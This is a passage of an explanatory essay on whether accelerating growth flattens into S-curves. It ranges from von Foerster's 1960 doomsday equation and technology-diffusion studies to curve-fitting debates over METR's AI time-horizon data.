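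Other instalments give faster rates. *The AI industrial explosion, part 3* estimates four to eight months per doubling if the economy chooses its production methods for speed. *The AI industrial explosion, part 4* considers lightweight solar power systems that last one year instead of 25. Energy production of this kind could double in ten days to a month, though Binder does not claim that chip factories and other complex industries could keep up.

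Production now grows far more slowly. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* reports that robot output doubles about every three years on average. The supply of high-precision reducers, a type of gear, limits humanoid robot production to roughly 500,000 a year, about 30 times current output, although Epoch AI expects this limit to rise. Readers of Binder's analysis disputed whether the most advanced chip production could double every year. He replied that chips are only a small share of the capital required, and that a larger industry can compensate for long lead times. One reader answered that scaling up such a complex industry might still fail, perhaps at the fourth doubling rather than the first.

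Binder's figure is best read as a limit on how fast an economy that does not yet exist could grow. His method assumes that twice as many factories produce twice as much, so it yields exponential growth with no ceiling. It does show that copying alone could speed up growth dramatically, even if no AI became more intelligent. Even a low ceiling would leave room for large changes. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, and a tenfold increase takes between three and four doublings.

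### Comparing the limits

Counting doublings puts processes of very different speeds on a common scale. The epidemic in the table starts with one case in a city of a million people.

| Replicator | Doubling time | Doublings before growth ends | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* in a one-litre flask | 20 minutes | About 40 | Food, waste or acidity |
| Epidemic with R₀ = 2 | About five days at first | About 20 | Too few susceptible people |
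| Neutrons in a uranium bomb | About ten nanoseconds | About 80 | Expansion of the core |
| Reindeer on St Matthew Island | About two and a half years | About 8 | Winter food |
| Freitas's nanoreplicators | About 70 seconds at first | About 110 | Heat, then living matter |

The sceptic is right that growth often stops well before the raw material runs out. A by-product of the growth, such as acid or heat, may stop it first, so the amount of matter and energy in the universe is a poor guide to where a particular process will stop. But the table doesn't give a typical number of doublings that could be applied to AI, because the totals range from 8 to 110 and each depends on details of the particular flask, island or bomb.

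Most of these replicators also only copy themselves. Freitas and Gilbreath noted that von Neumann largely did not explore whether machines could improve with each generation. Improvement can raise the maximum size of a population as well as its growth rate. In a long-running experiment begun by the biologist Richard Lenski, twelve populations of *E. coli* lived on a small daily ration of sugar in a liquid that also contained citrate, which they could not use. After about 31,500 generations, one population evolved the ability to feed on the citrate and grew to several times its former size in the same flask.

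## Have population and technology followed S-curves?

Lenski's bacteria raised their own population limit once, and people have raised theirs many times. Farming, fertiliser and modern medicine each let the Earth support more people. World population is therefore a hard test for the claim that growth curves are normally sigmoid.

### The doomsday equation

In November 1960, the journal *Science* published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". Heinz von Foerster, an expert in cybernetics (the study of control and communication), wrote it with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, whom SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) describes as two of his students. They accepted that crowding slows growth in fruit flies and bacteria, which is why the logistic curve fits them. But people can communicate and work together against nature, so a larger human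 population might be better at keeping its members alive, and the growth rate might rise with numbers instead of falling.

They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population covering nearly 2,000 years, and obtained

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where N is the number of people and t is the date in years. The exponent is so close to 1 that this is almost exactly the hyperbola with r = 2. The population doubles each time half of the remaining time runs out, and it becomes infinite in mid-November 2026, give or take five and a half years. People would not starve, the authors wrote, but would be "squeezed to death". The paper was partly a joke. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth’s Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) points out that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, and TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that he did not really believe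 in an infinite population.

The curve fit well, though, with the estimates typically differing from it by about 7%. The table compares the equation with modern estimates for the years since, in billions of people at mid-year.

| Year | Equation | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 29 | 7.9 |
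| 2026 | 480 | 8.3 |

The population stayed above the equation's prediction for about thirty years, then fell below it around 1993. Critics had called the paper "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd" in letters to *Science*, but the economist Javier Birchenall, whose 2026 essay Nautilus describes, found that it was more accurate in the 1960s and 1970s than conventional projections, which were repeatedly too low.

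The trend had broken long before that. The annual growth rate peaked at about 2.3% in 1963, three years after the paper appeared, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*. "He got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right", the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen said in Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026). The break was not visible in the population totals at first because growth under the equation was only about 1.6% in 1963. The real population was growing faster and built up a lead that took decades to disappear.

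The date has now passed, and about 8.3 billion people are alive. The UN estimates this year's growth at 0.83% and the average number of children per woman at 2.23, according to the Egyptian news site Sada El-Balad (2026). IBTimes UK reports that the UN expects the population to peak at roughly 10.3 billion in the 2080s and then shrink slightly by 2100.

The population curve is flattening, as sceptics of explosive growth say, but it has not been logistic. On a logistic curve the percentage growth rate falls from the beginning, whereas the human growth rate rose, with interruptions, for most of two thousand years. *Verhulst correction to Doomsday model* adds a ceiling to the 1960 equation and finds curves that fit the population data reasonably well. If the UN's projections are right, the whole history will look roughly like an S whose lower half is a hyperbola.

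The equation also fails when run too far backwards. The authors calculated that it puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, many times the age of the universe. Birchenall similarly warns about extrapolating from a single era. An observer in 200 BCE who extended the trend since the start of farming would have expected today's population by the year 1000.

### More people, more ideas

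The economist Michael Kremer proposed a mechanism for this kind of growth in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). He began with the fact that ideas do not get used up, so any number of farmers can use the idea of the plough. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, and everyone can share the result, technology improves at a percentage rate proportional to the number of people.

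Kremer combined this with Malthus's assumption that population grows until income falls back to subsistence. Better technology then leads to more people instead of richer people, and population grows in step with technology. With N for population and c for a constant, the result is

dN/dt = cN²,

which is again the hyperbola with r = 2. The loop behind it is the same as in the population model that Sandberg described.

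Using population estimates going back a million years, Kremer found that for most of history the growth rate rose roughly in proportion to the population, as his theory predicts. He also used a natural experiment from the end of the last ice age, when rising seas separated the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island from the joined continents of Africa, Europe and Asia. If more people produce more ideas, the largest region should have advanced furthest. By about 1500, Africa, Europe and Asia had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, in that order. The people of Flinders Island had died out. This ranking matches Kremer's theory, but it covers only five regions, which also differed in climate, crops and animals that people could tame.

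The loop broke because richer people stopped having larger families. The number of children per woman fell from four in the mid-1970s to about 2.2 now, according to dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst*. The reasons include easier access to contraception, education and jobs for women, and the move to cities, according to IBTimes UK. Von Foerster and his co-authors had recommended halving the birth rate, and it is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, according to SciTechDaily. They had imagined a deliberate control mechanism they called a "peoplo-stat". Some governments used coercion, most notably China's, but much of the fall came from families' own choices.

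Population growth did not slow because matter or energy ran short. Food production per person and energy use both rose as it slowed. This history therefore supports the objection's conclusion that accelerating growth stops before it reaches infinity, but not the reason usually given for it. It also shows that a feedback loop can run for two thousand years and then fail at a step that nobody had included in the equation.

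Alexander (2019) argues in *1960*, a blog essay about von Foerster's equation, that AI might restart the feedback loop between economic growth and new ideas. Economic growth continued after the 1960s, but it no longer produced extra people to have ideas. If AI systems could do research, money could buy researchers directly. Alexander called the essay very speculative. The fall in human birth rates tells us little about AI, because it happened as richer people chose to have fewer children, and the supply of AI systems doesn't depend on that choice. Some other part of the loop could still fail for AI.

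David Roodman made a more careful version of the hyperbolic model in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy. He replaced population with gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, and allowed for random shocks such as plagues and recessions. He fitted the model to estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Most observations fell near the middle of the range the model gave for them. In the median case, output became infinite in 2047.

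Roodman did not expect this to happen, and noted that it contradicts physics. When he added natural resources that production can use up, output collapsed instead of exploding. He took the good fit as a sign that the human economy is unstable, more than that it is bound to accelerate. The fit depends heavily on figures for ancient output, which are largely guesswork. Growth on a hyperbola also keeps speeding up, but the best recent data show that the world economy has grown more slowly since the 1970s than it did in the 1950s and 1960s.

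### How technologies spread

S-curves have fit the spread of new technologies better. Economists traditionally measure this spread by the share of possible users who have adopted a technology. Since Zvi Griliches studied hybrid corn in 1957, they have often found that a logistic curve fits well, partly because a share cannot rise above 100% and so has to flatten.

In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006) used measures that also include how intensively people use a technology. For example, they counted card payments per person instead of the share of people with a card. Payments per person can keep rising after every adult has a card.

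They collected data on about 115 technologies in more than 150 countries over 200 years. This gave them 5,700 pairs of one technology and one country, and they tried to fit a logistic curve to each. The curves failed in several ways:

- In 23% of the pairs they could not fit a logistic curve at all, probably because the data had too little curvature.
- In 462 pairs use fell, apparently without a better technology to explain it. In Tanzania the number of cars grew more slowly than the population.
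- In more than 200 pairs the fitted curve implied that people had started using the technology implausibly early, usually before its invention. In nearly 300 others it started implausibly late.
- In 1,171 pairs they judged that the ceiling was moving, as with electricity, telephones and air travel.

Comin and colleagues concluded that a logistic curve poorly described 3,507 pairs, or 62% of the total. The share of farmland planted with modern crop varieties, which has a natural maximum, was one of the cases that did look S-shaped.

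The 62% is less certain than it looks. The 1,171 pairs with moving ceilings were ruled out by judging whole technologies from their charts, not by testing each country. Without those pairs, the figure would be 41%. Some of the series without enough curvature may have been too short. A logistic curve is symmetrical, so a technology that rose quickly and flattened slowly could fail these checks while still following another kind of S-curve. Nearly half of the technologies were medical.

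Even so, the results count against the claim that logistic growth is the normal pattern, though they do not show that anything grows forever. A limit that rises over time still restricts growth, and electricity use per person will presumably stop rising one day. The study also measured how much people used each technology, and a technology can spread to everyone without improving.

### Stacked S-curves

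Performance often rises through a series of technologies, each with its own limit. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of the airspeed record, which went through three or four generations of engine. Designers improved each kind of engine until it approached its limit and a better kind replaced it.

The first official airspeed record, in 1906, was 41 km/h. In 1939 a German propeller plane reached 755 km/h, about 18 times as fast, and propellers were by then close to their limit. Jets passed that speed within a few years. In 1976 the SR-71, an American spy plane, set a record of about 3,530 km/h that has stood for fifty years.

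Astral Codex Ten attributes the end of the series both to the limits of the engines and to a lack of economic and regulatory will to build anything better. The second reason seems to be the main one, because much faster flight was already possible but few people needed it. In 1967 the X-15, a rocket plane dropped from a bomber, reached about 7,270 km/h, but the official category excluded planes launched this way.

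Transistor counts have grown exponentially for longer. Intel's first microprocessor had about 2,300 transistors in 1971, and Nvidia's Blackwell processor of 2024, which joins two chips, has 208 billion. That is about 26 doublings in 53 years, or one every two years. Engineers had to redesign the transistor to keep this going. Flat transistors leaked too much current as they shrank, so in 2012 Intel began selling chips with fin-shaped transistors, which controlled the current better. In newer designs, the gate that controls the current completely surrounds the channel it flows through.

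Clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second, rose about 5,000-fold between 1971 and 2004 on the same line of chips but has less than doubled since. Until the mid-2000s, smaller transistors needed less voltage, so chips could run faster without overheating. When that stopped, manufacturers put several processors on each chip instead. Whether computer chips hit a limit twenty years ago therefore depends on whether one measures transistor count or clock speed.

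A small example shows how S-curves can combine into something that looks exponential. Suppose a new technology matures every ten years, and each has a ceiling ten times higher than the last. Let technology n have a ceiling of 10ⁿ and reach half of it in year 10n, so that its performance in year t is

10ⁿ / (1 + e^(−(t − 10n)/2)).

Everyone uses whichever technology is best at the time. The table compares their performance with a steady exponential that multiplies by ten each decade.

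| Year | Best technology | Its performance | Steady exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 14 | 1 | 8.8 | 12.6 |
| 16 | 2 | 11.9 | 19.9 |
| 20 | 2 | 50 | 50 |
| 30 | 3 | 500 | 500 |
| 40 | 4 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

The combined curve has a flat stretch in every decade, but it always stays above half the steady exponential. On a logarithmic chart covering several decades, it would look like a slightly wavy straight line. Technology 1 is nearly exhausted in year 14, but overall performance is still nearly six times higher by year 20.

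If technology 4 arrives twenty years late, performance stays just below 1,000 from about year 36 until about year 55. Nobody could predict the delay from performance figures before year 35, because technology 3 is the best available until then in either case. If technology 4 never arrives, performance levels off permanently. If each technology comes sooner than the last and matures faster, the combined curve is super-exponential. The shape of the combined curve therefore depends on when each new S-curve starts and how high it goes.

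### Kurzweil and Modis

The inventor Ray Kurzweil built his forecast of a technological singularity on this pattern. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he traced the computing power that a fixed sum of money could buy through five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. He agreed that each followed an S-curve, but argued that as one approaches its limits, the pressure to find a replacement grows and the next one takes over. By his figures, the doubling time shortened from about three years early in the twentieth century to about one year at its end.

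Theodore Modis accepted that S-curves stack, but concluded that the combined curve should flatten too, because a series of small S-curves can add up to a large one. He had compiled a list of the main turning points in the history of the universe, from the Big Bang to the internet, and Kurzweil used it as evidence of acceleration. Modis found that a logistic curve also fitted the list. On that curve, the pace of change was near its peak around the end of the twentieth century and would slow from then on.

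Neither man's evidence settles the matter. Kurzweil's argument from pressure explains why people look for a successor technology, but not why they find one in time. Aircraft designers had several ideas for going faster, yet the speed record stopped rising. Kurzweil also chose a measure, computing power per dollar, on which replacements had kept arriving, and its history looks very different from that of clock speed or airspeed.

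Modis is right that a stack of S-curves can itself be an S-curve, but this does not show where its ceiling is. His estimate came from a list of turning points, and choosing them takes a lot of judgement. It is hard to know whether the internet belongs on the same list as the origin of life, and historians a thousand years from now might drop several recent entries. Adding or removing a few would change how fast history seems to be accelerating.

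### AI's own slowdowns

AI has had at least two "AI winters", periods when funding and interest collapsed. People usually date them to about 1974–1980 and 1987–2000. If AI progress comes from stacked S-curves, the winters look like the gaps between curves, and sceptics cite them as proof that the next curve can be late.

Others reply that progress continued while funding disappeared. A chart of the strength of chess programs has no obvious gap in these years. Belle reached master level in 1983, Deep Thought beat a grandmaster in tournament play in 1988, and Deep Blue defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, well into the second winter.

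But chess may be too favorable an example. The programs improved largely because faster chips let them examine more positions, and chips were getting faster for reasons that had little to do with AI. Other approaches stalled, such as expert systems, which applied rules written by human specialists. Companies invested heavily in them in the 1980s, but the rules were expensive to maintain and failed easily in unusual cases. The market collapsed with no replacement ready.

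Deep learning, which would eventually produce the next curve, already existed in outline. A 1986 paper had shown how to train neural networks with several layers by passing their errors backwards through the layers. But these networks needed far more data and computing power than researchers had, and it took 26 years, until 2012, for one to win a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

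## Can the flattening be predicted from the data?

Most of the information about an S-curve's ceiling comes from data collected after growth has begun to slow, so it is hard to predict the flattening in advance. This is true even though a logistic curve needs only three numbers (the growth rate, the ceiling and the date of the inflection point) and often fits past data very well. The start of a climb is also hard to predict. Nobody in 1986 could have worked out from the performance of neural networks that their next steep climb would begin in 2012.

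### Why early data barely constrain the ceiling

On a logistic curve, a distant ceiling barely slows growth. A quantity that would grow at 50% a year without a ceiling grows at 49.5% if the ceiling is 100 times its present level, and at 49.995% if the ceiling is 10,000 times that level. Few economic or technological statistics are accurate enough to distinguish these two rates, even though one ceiling is 100 times higher than the other.

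Statisticians call a parameter non-identifiable when the data cannot determine it. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* (2022) shows that the maximum size of a logistic curve is non-identifiable from early data, because it drops out of the formula for that part of the curve. Adding data from the middle of the curve helps only somewhat. In simulations with early and middle data, *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) still found an extremely wide range of plausible maximum sizes.

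Those results assume that growth really is logistic. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, considered what happens if it isn't. They replaced Verhulst's crowding term with a brake that stays off until the quantity reaches half its ceiling:

dA/dt = kA · min(1, 2 − 2A/K).

Below K/2 this is an exact exponential, whatever K is, so even infinitely many perfect measurements in that range would give no information about the ceiling. Something similar can happen in less artificial models. In a simulated epidemic with two groups of people, two different sets of assumptions about immunity and incubation produced the same case counts for 18 days and then very different ones.

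Fits to incomplete data also tend to put the inflection point too early and the ceiling too low. When Sandberg and colleagues repeatedly fitted logistic curves to a simulated outbreak, the estimated inflection point stayed close to the date of the forecast until the real one arrived, and early estimates of the ceiling tended towards twice the current level. The two errors go together because a logistic curve reaches its inflection point at half its ceiling. They suggest treating a ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think growth meets resistance very early.

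*Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, mentions the view that no estimate of the ceiling is trustworthy before the curve reaches its midpoint. It also describes tables that give the uncertainty in each parameter, based on how noisy the data are and how much of the curve they cover. The tables are useful if the curve is already known to be logistic, which early data cannot establish.

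Outside knowledge, such as the amount of food in a flask or the number of people in a city, helps more than extra data points. Even knowing the growth rate helps. Sandberg and colleagues took five noisy measurements from a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, stopping about a quarter of the way up, and repeated this 500 times. Their average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. But this was an easy test, because they allowed only ceilings between 0 and 2, and the correct answer was the midpoint of that range.

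### Forecasts that flattened too soon

A logistic curve can forecast well for decades and still have the wrong ceiling. In 1920 the biologist Raymond Pearl and the statistician Lowell Reed fitted one to the population of the United States. The curve had an inflection point in 1914 and a ceiling of about 197 million, a little under twice the population at the time. Its predictions for the 1930 and 1950 censuses were within about 2%. But the population passed the ceiling in the late 1960s, after the baby boom, and is now about 340 million.

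Oil forecasters had reason to expect a limit, since the ground contains a finite amount of oil. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that American production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. American production did peak in 1970, though fracking later lifted it to new records. World production continued to rise while forecasters kept predicting an imminent peak. Sandberg and colleagues also cite a peer-reviewed paper of July 2020 that predicted 14.12 million Covid infections worldwide. Official counts were more than ten times as high by the following year.

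Astral Codex Ten adds two examples to what it calls a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame". The United Nations repeatedly projected that countries' falling birth rates would soon level off, but they kept falling. Edition after edition of the International Energy Agency's annual *World Energy Outlook* similarly showed new solar installations levelling off, but they rose from about 17 gigawatts in 2010 to roughly 600 in 2024. The agency describes its projections as scenarios that depend on government policy, so they are not quite failed forecasts, but they made the flattening look much closer than it was.

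A hall of fame of failed forecasts includes only those its author chose, so it doesn't show how often such forecasts fail. Von Foerster's population equation had the opposite error because it included no slowdown. The examples show that a finite resource and a close fit to past data are not enough to predict when growth will flatten.

### A sigmoid for AI

The most widely discussed attempt to find the bend in AI progress uses data from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks the length of task that each system can complete. METR pays skilled people to do tasks, mostly in software engineering, and records how long they take. AI systems then attempt the same tasks several times. For each system, METR fits the curve

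chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time the task takes a person and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The system succeeds half the time when t equals h, and METR calls h the 50% time horizon. A system with a horizon of one hour has an even chance at a task that takes a skilled person an hour, however long the system itself takes.

METR originally found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks in January, which changed the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. A ceiling at 100 times today's horizon would currently lengthen a 131-day doubling time by just over one day, much less than the 34-day change caused by the new tasks.

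Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that a plateau explained METR's data just as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of the 15 systems that METR had classed as state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. They gave the version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, the firmer title *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but their stated aim was still to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were.

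Ge and colleagues compared five curves by mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between each curve and METR's horizons. Its square root gives a typical miss in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| One sigmoid | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Two sigmoids, for base models and reasoning | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Two flexible curves (splines) | 512 | 23 minutes |
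| Two exponentials | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The single sigmoid has by far the lowest error in the table, but it is the only curve that was fitted by minimising that error. METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, so a twofold error counts equally for a weak system and a strong one. In raw minutes, the same percentage error counts for much more when the horizon is long. On the older set of tasks, GPT-4 had a horizon of about 5 minutes and GPT-5 about 138. Putting GPT-4 at 10 minutes, a twofold error, adds only 25 to the total squared error, while missing GPT-5 by 10% adds about 190. On a logarithmic scale, the twofold error would add about fifty times as much as the 10% one.

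The early systems therefore have almost no influence on the sigmoid, which mainly describes the last year or so of data. Horizons were around 100 minutes in June 2025, so an inflection point at that date implies a ceiling of roughly 200 minutes. The last system in the data had already reached about 160 minutes. Sandberg and colleagues found that such fits tend to put the inflection point near the present and the ceiling not far above the latest value, whether or not growth is about to stop.

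Ge and colleagues' second model has a better rationale. It separates the ability of the underlying language model from its ability to reason, meaning to work through a problem in writing before answering, which OpenAI's o1 introduced in September 2024. If B and R are sigmoids that depend on the release date, the horizon is

h = γ₁ · B · (1 + γ₂ · R),

where γ₁ and γ₂ are constants and R counts only for reasoning models. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for the base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, base models were running out of steam when reasoning arrived and kept the total climbing. The model's forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens.

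They also proved a theorem about stacked technologies whose effects multiply. Let n technologies follow identical sigmoids, spaced a time α apart:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − nα), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and α is at least 2.

Before x = 0, all n factors grow exponentially, so f grows roughly as e^(nx). Each technology that passes its inflection point lowers the percentage growth rate by about one unit. After the last one passes, f stays between a quarter and 1 forever. So a product of S-curves can look exponential for a long time and still flatten.

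The theorem doesn't predict when the flattening will occur, because n is assumed. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that their model assumes a plateau unless another breakthrough arrives, and that only people who know the field can judge whether one will. They also acknowledged that they tested every curve on the same few data points used to fit it, that their models have more parameters than METR's, and that they had not shown that base ability and reasoning multiply. They called continued exponential growth plausible.

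### The systems that came afterwards

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 five days after the last system in Ge and colleagues' data. METR estimated its horizon at 320 minutes, or about 290 on the older tasks, in a January table published eleven days before the preprint. That was already well above the ceiling implied by the single sigmoid. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, and METR later put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

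The old exponential forecast was also too low. Doubling every seven months from 160 minutes in November 2025 would have given about five and a half hours in July 2026, less than half of what Opus 4.6 had reached in February.

The exact values are uncertain, as METR warned in March 2026. The test set had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, so a few of the longest tasks could strongly affect the result for a system near the top of the range. METR considered readings above 16 hours unreliable. Without the tasks that had been made public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR had also just corrected a modelling mistake that had raised recent horizons by up to 20%. None of these problems makes a ceiling of about 200 minutes plausible, but they make it hard to tell whether growth at the top of the range was speeding up or slowing down.

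Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks in its November update and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. AI systems did worse on tasks that required judgement, and METR staff considered none of the evaluations designed by AI systems useful.

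The measured doubling time seems robust, unlike the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, a bias that remains untested. Even a perfectly measured doubling time describes only the growth so far, which can be the same for curves with very different ceilings.

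Whether METR's tasks resemble real work is also disputed. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that they are too tidy, and that horizons on OpenAI's own research tasks are much shorter and have grown much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart would suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* partly supports this. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents succeeded at an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so their 50% horizon on such work was at most a few hours. But that success rate had doubled from 23% in March. Naam's evidence suggests a lower and slower curve than METR's, but it doesn't show that the curve has started to flatten.

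### Four curves, eight curves and a hyperbola

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis posted on LessWrong, fits four curves for how AI systems' ability changes over time. It treats the tasks like exam questions, giving each system an ability score and each task a difficulty that depends on its length plus some random variation. The four curves are a straight line (exponential growth in horizons), two accelerating curves, and an S-curve with a ceiling.

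All four fit the data about equally well but give different forecasts. The mean date for a horizon of one month is September 2028 on the straight line and November 2027 on the faster accelerating curve. For a horizon of 125 years, the dates are July 2032 and December 2029. The S-curve almost never reaches either level. A METR researcher replied that data going back to 2019 would favour the straight line or a slight acceleration. The author added the older data and got much the same results, apart from a kink in 2024 that no single smooth curve fits well.

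The reanalysis puts the doubling time at 4.3 months, with a 95% range from 3.7 to 5.1. Growth would have to slow by about 15% to be distinguishable from that uncertainty. A logistic curve's relative growth rate has fallen by 15% when the curve reaches 15% of its ceiling, which at this pace is about eleven months before the inflection point. The actual warning would be shorter, because measuring the new growth rate requires results from several months of new systems.

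The data are no more useful for confirming an explosion than for ruling one out. The author also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date, but the data barely changed the estimate of that date from the one implied by the starting assumptions. In an earlier forum dispute, one writer reported that a hyperbola fit METR's horizons better than an exponential did, but he had fitted the hyperbola to raw minutes and the exponential to logarithms. A reader repeated the comparison using the same scale for both, and the exponential fit better on either scale. The original writer accepted the correction.

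*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, used a stricter test. It fitted eight curves to the data available up to a cutoff date, checked their predictions for later systems, then moved the cutoff forward and repeated the process. The main score was the prediction error over the six months after each cutoff. The test covered four measures: METR's horizons on a logarithmic scale, an index of mathematics tests, a set of unusual programming problems called WeirdML, and Epoch AI's own Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

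Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. Two straight lines fit those three best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with the reasoning line two to three times as steep. WeirdML, the fourth, showed no acceleration, though it allows systems only five attempts and no outside tools, and it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Epoch AI cautioned that the other three measures concentrate on mathematics and programming, where companies can check answers automatically and train on the results.

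None of the eight curves has a ceiling, so the comparison could not have favored a plateau. Two of them allow for a change to slower growth, but in most of the data growth sped up instead. Epoch AI and Ge and colleagues agree that reasoning models boosted progress in late 2024. They disagree about whether that boost is already fading, which would be hard to tell from data ending in early 2026.

Newer evidence suggests further acceleration, at least at one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined both public and unreleased systems. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that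 METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the assessment. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public systems could reasonably see a single jump followed by the old rate of progress, but that including the unreleased systems makes the acceleration look lasting.

### Flattening depends on the scale

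Scores on a benchmark measured in percentages can't exceed 100%, so they have to flatten even if the systems taking it improve steadily forever. The standard model of exam scores shows how. Suppose a system's ability rises by one unit a year, and each unit multiplies its time horizon by four. Suppose also that its chance of answering a typical question correctly is 1/(1 + e^(4 − ability)).

| Year | Ability | Benchmark score | Time horizon |
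|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2% | 1 minute |
| 2 | 2 | 12% | 16 minutes |
| 4 | 4 | 50% | 4.3 hours |
| 6 | 6 | 88% | 68 hours |
| 8 | 8 | 98% | 1,092 hours |

The same progress is a straight line in the second column, an S-curve in the third and an exponential in the fourth. The benchmark score has an inflection point in year 4, although the system's underlying rate of progress doesn't change that year. In real data, recent progress likewise looks roughly straight on Epoch AI's index and exponential in METR's time horizons. Unlike a percentage, a time horizon has no upper limit, and it could become infinite even if everything else stayed finite.

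OpenAI's figures for its own research tasks raise a similar difficulty. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. The gains were almost equal in percentage points, but the gain on the longer tasks was larger relative to the starting rate.

A future bend in METR's time-horizon chart could come from the tasks, with no change in the underlying rate of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimated how hard each of METR's 228 tasks was for AI systems and compared this with how long the tasks took people. Difficulty rose steadily with length over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. So going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen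 and Fithian do not dispute the overall exponential trend, but they warn that longer tasks might contain another flat stretch or an unusually steep one.

Anyone who says that AI progress is a sigmoid therefore needs to say how they are measuring it. Ge and colleagues' inflection point is for progress measured in minutes of human work. With a benchmark score or an ability index, the inflection point would generally fall on a different date or not exist.

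### How long should a trend last by default?

Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten proposes Lindy's law as a fallback for people who think they know nothing about what drives the trend. Under this law, a process should on average continue for about as long as it has already lasted. He gives the example of a geyser with a sign showing the time since its last eruption. An eruption in the next hour is very unlikely if the sign shows 100,000 years, but quite likely if it shows ten minutes.

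The calculation assumes that the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in the trend's lifetime. A trend that has lasted t years then ends within the next s years with probability

s / (t + s).

Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, which makes it seven years old. That gives a 2/9 (22%) chance that it ends within two years and an even chance that it lasts at least seven more. He says he isn't sure what the assumption behind these estimates means for AI.

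The estimate depends heavily on the starting date. If the trend began with the image-recognition breakthrough of 2012, it is 14 years old and has about a 13% chance of ending within two years. But Alexander's rule concerns the time since a trend last changed shape, and Epoch AI found a change when reasoning models arrived in 2024. Counting from then gives about 50%, which is the chance of any change in the trend, including a speed-up, and not only of a plateau.

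The present is not a random moment in the trend either. People started to argue about this chart because growth had become spectacular, which may be more likely at some stages of a trend than at others. Alexander would also agree that real knowledge, such as how many data centres companies can build or how much more they can spend, should replace a rule that uses only the trend's age.

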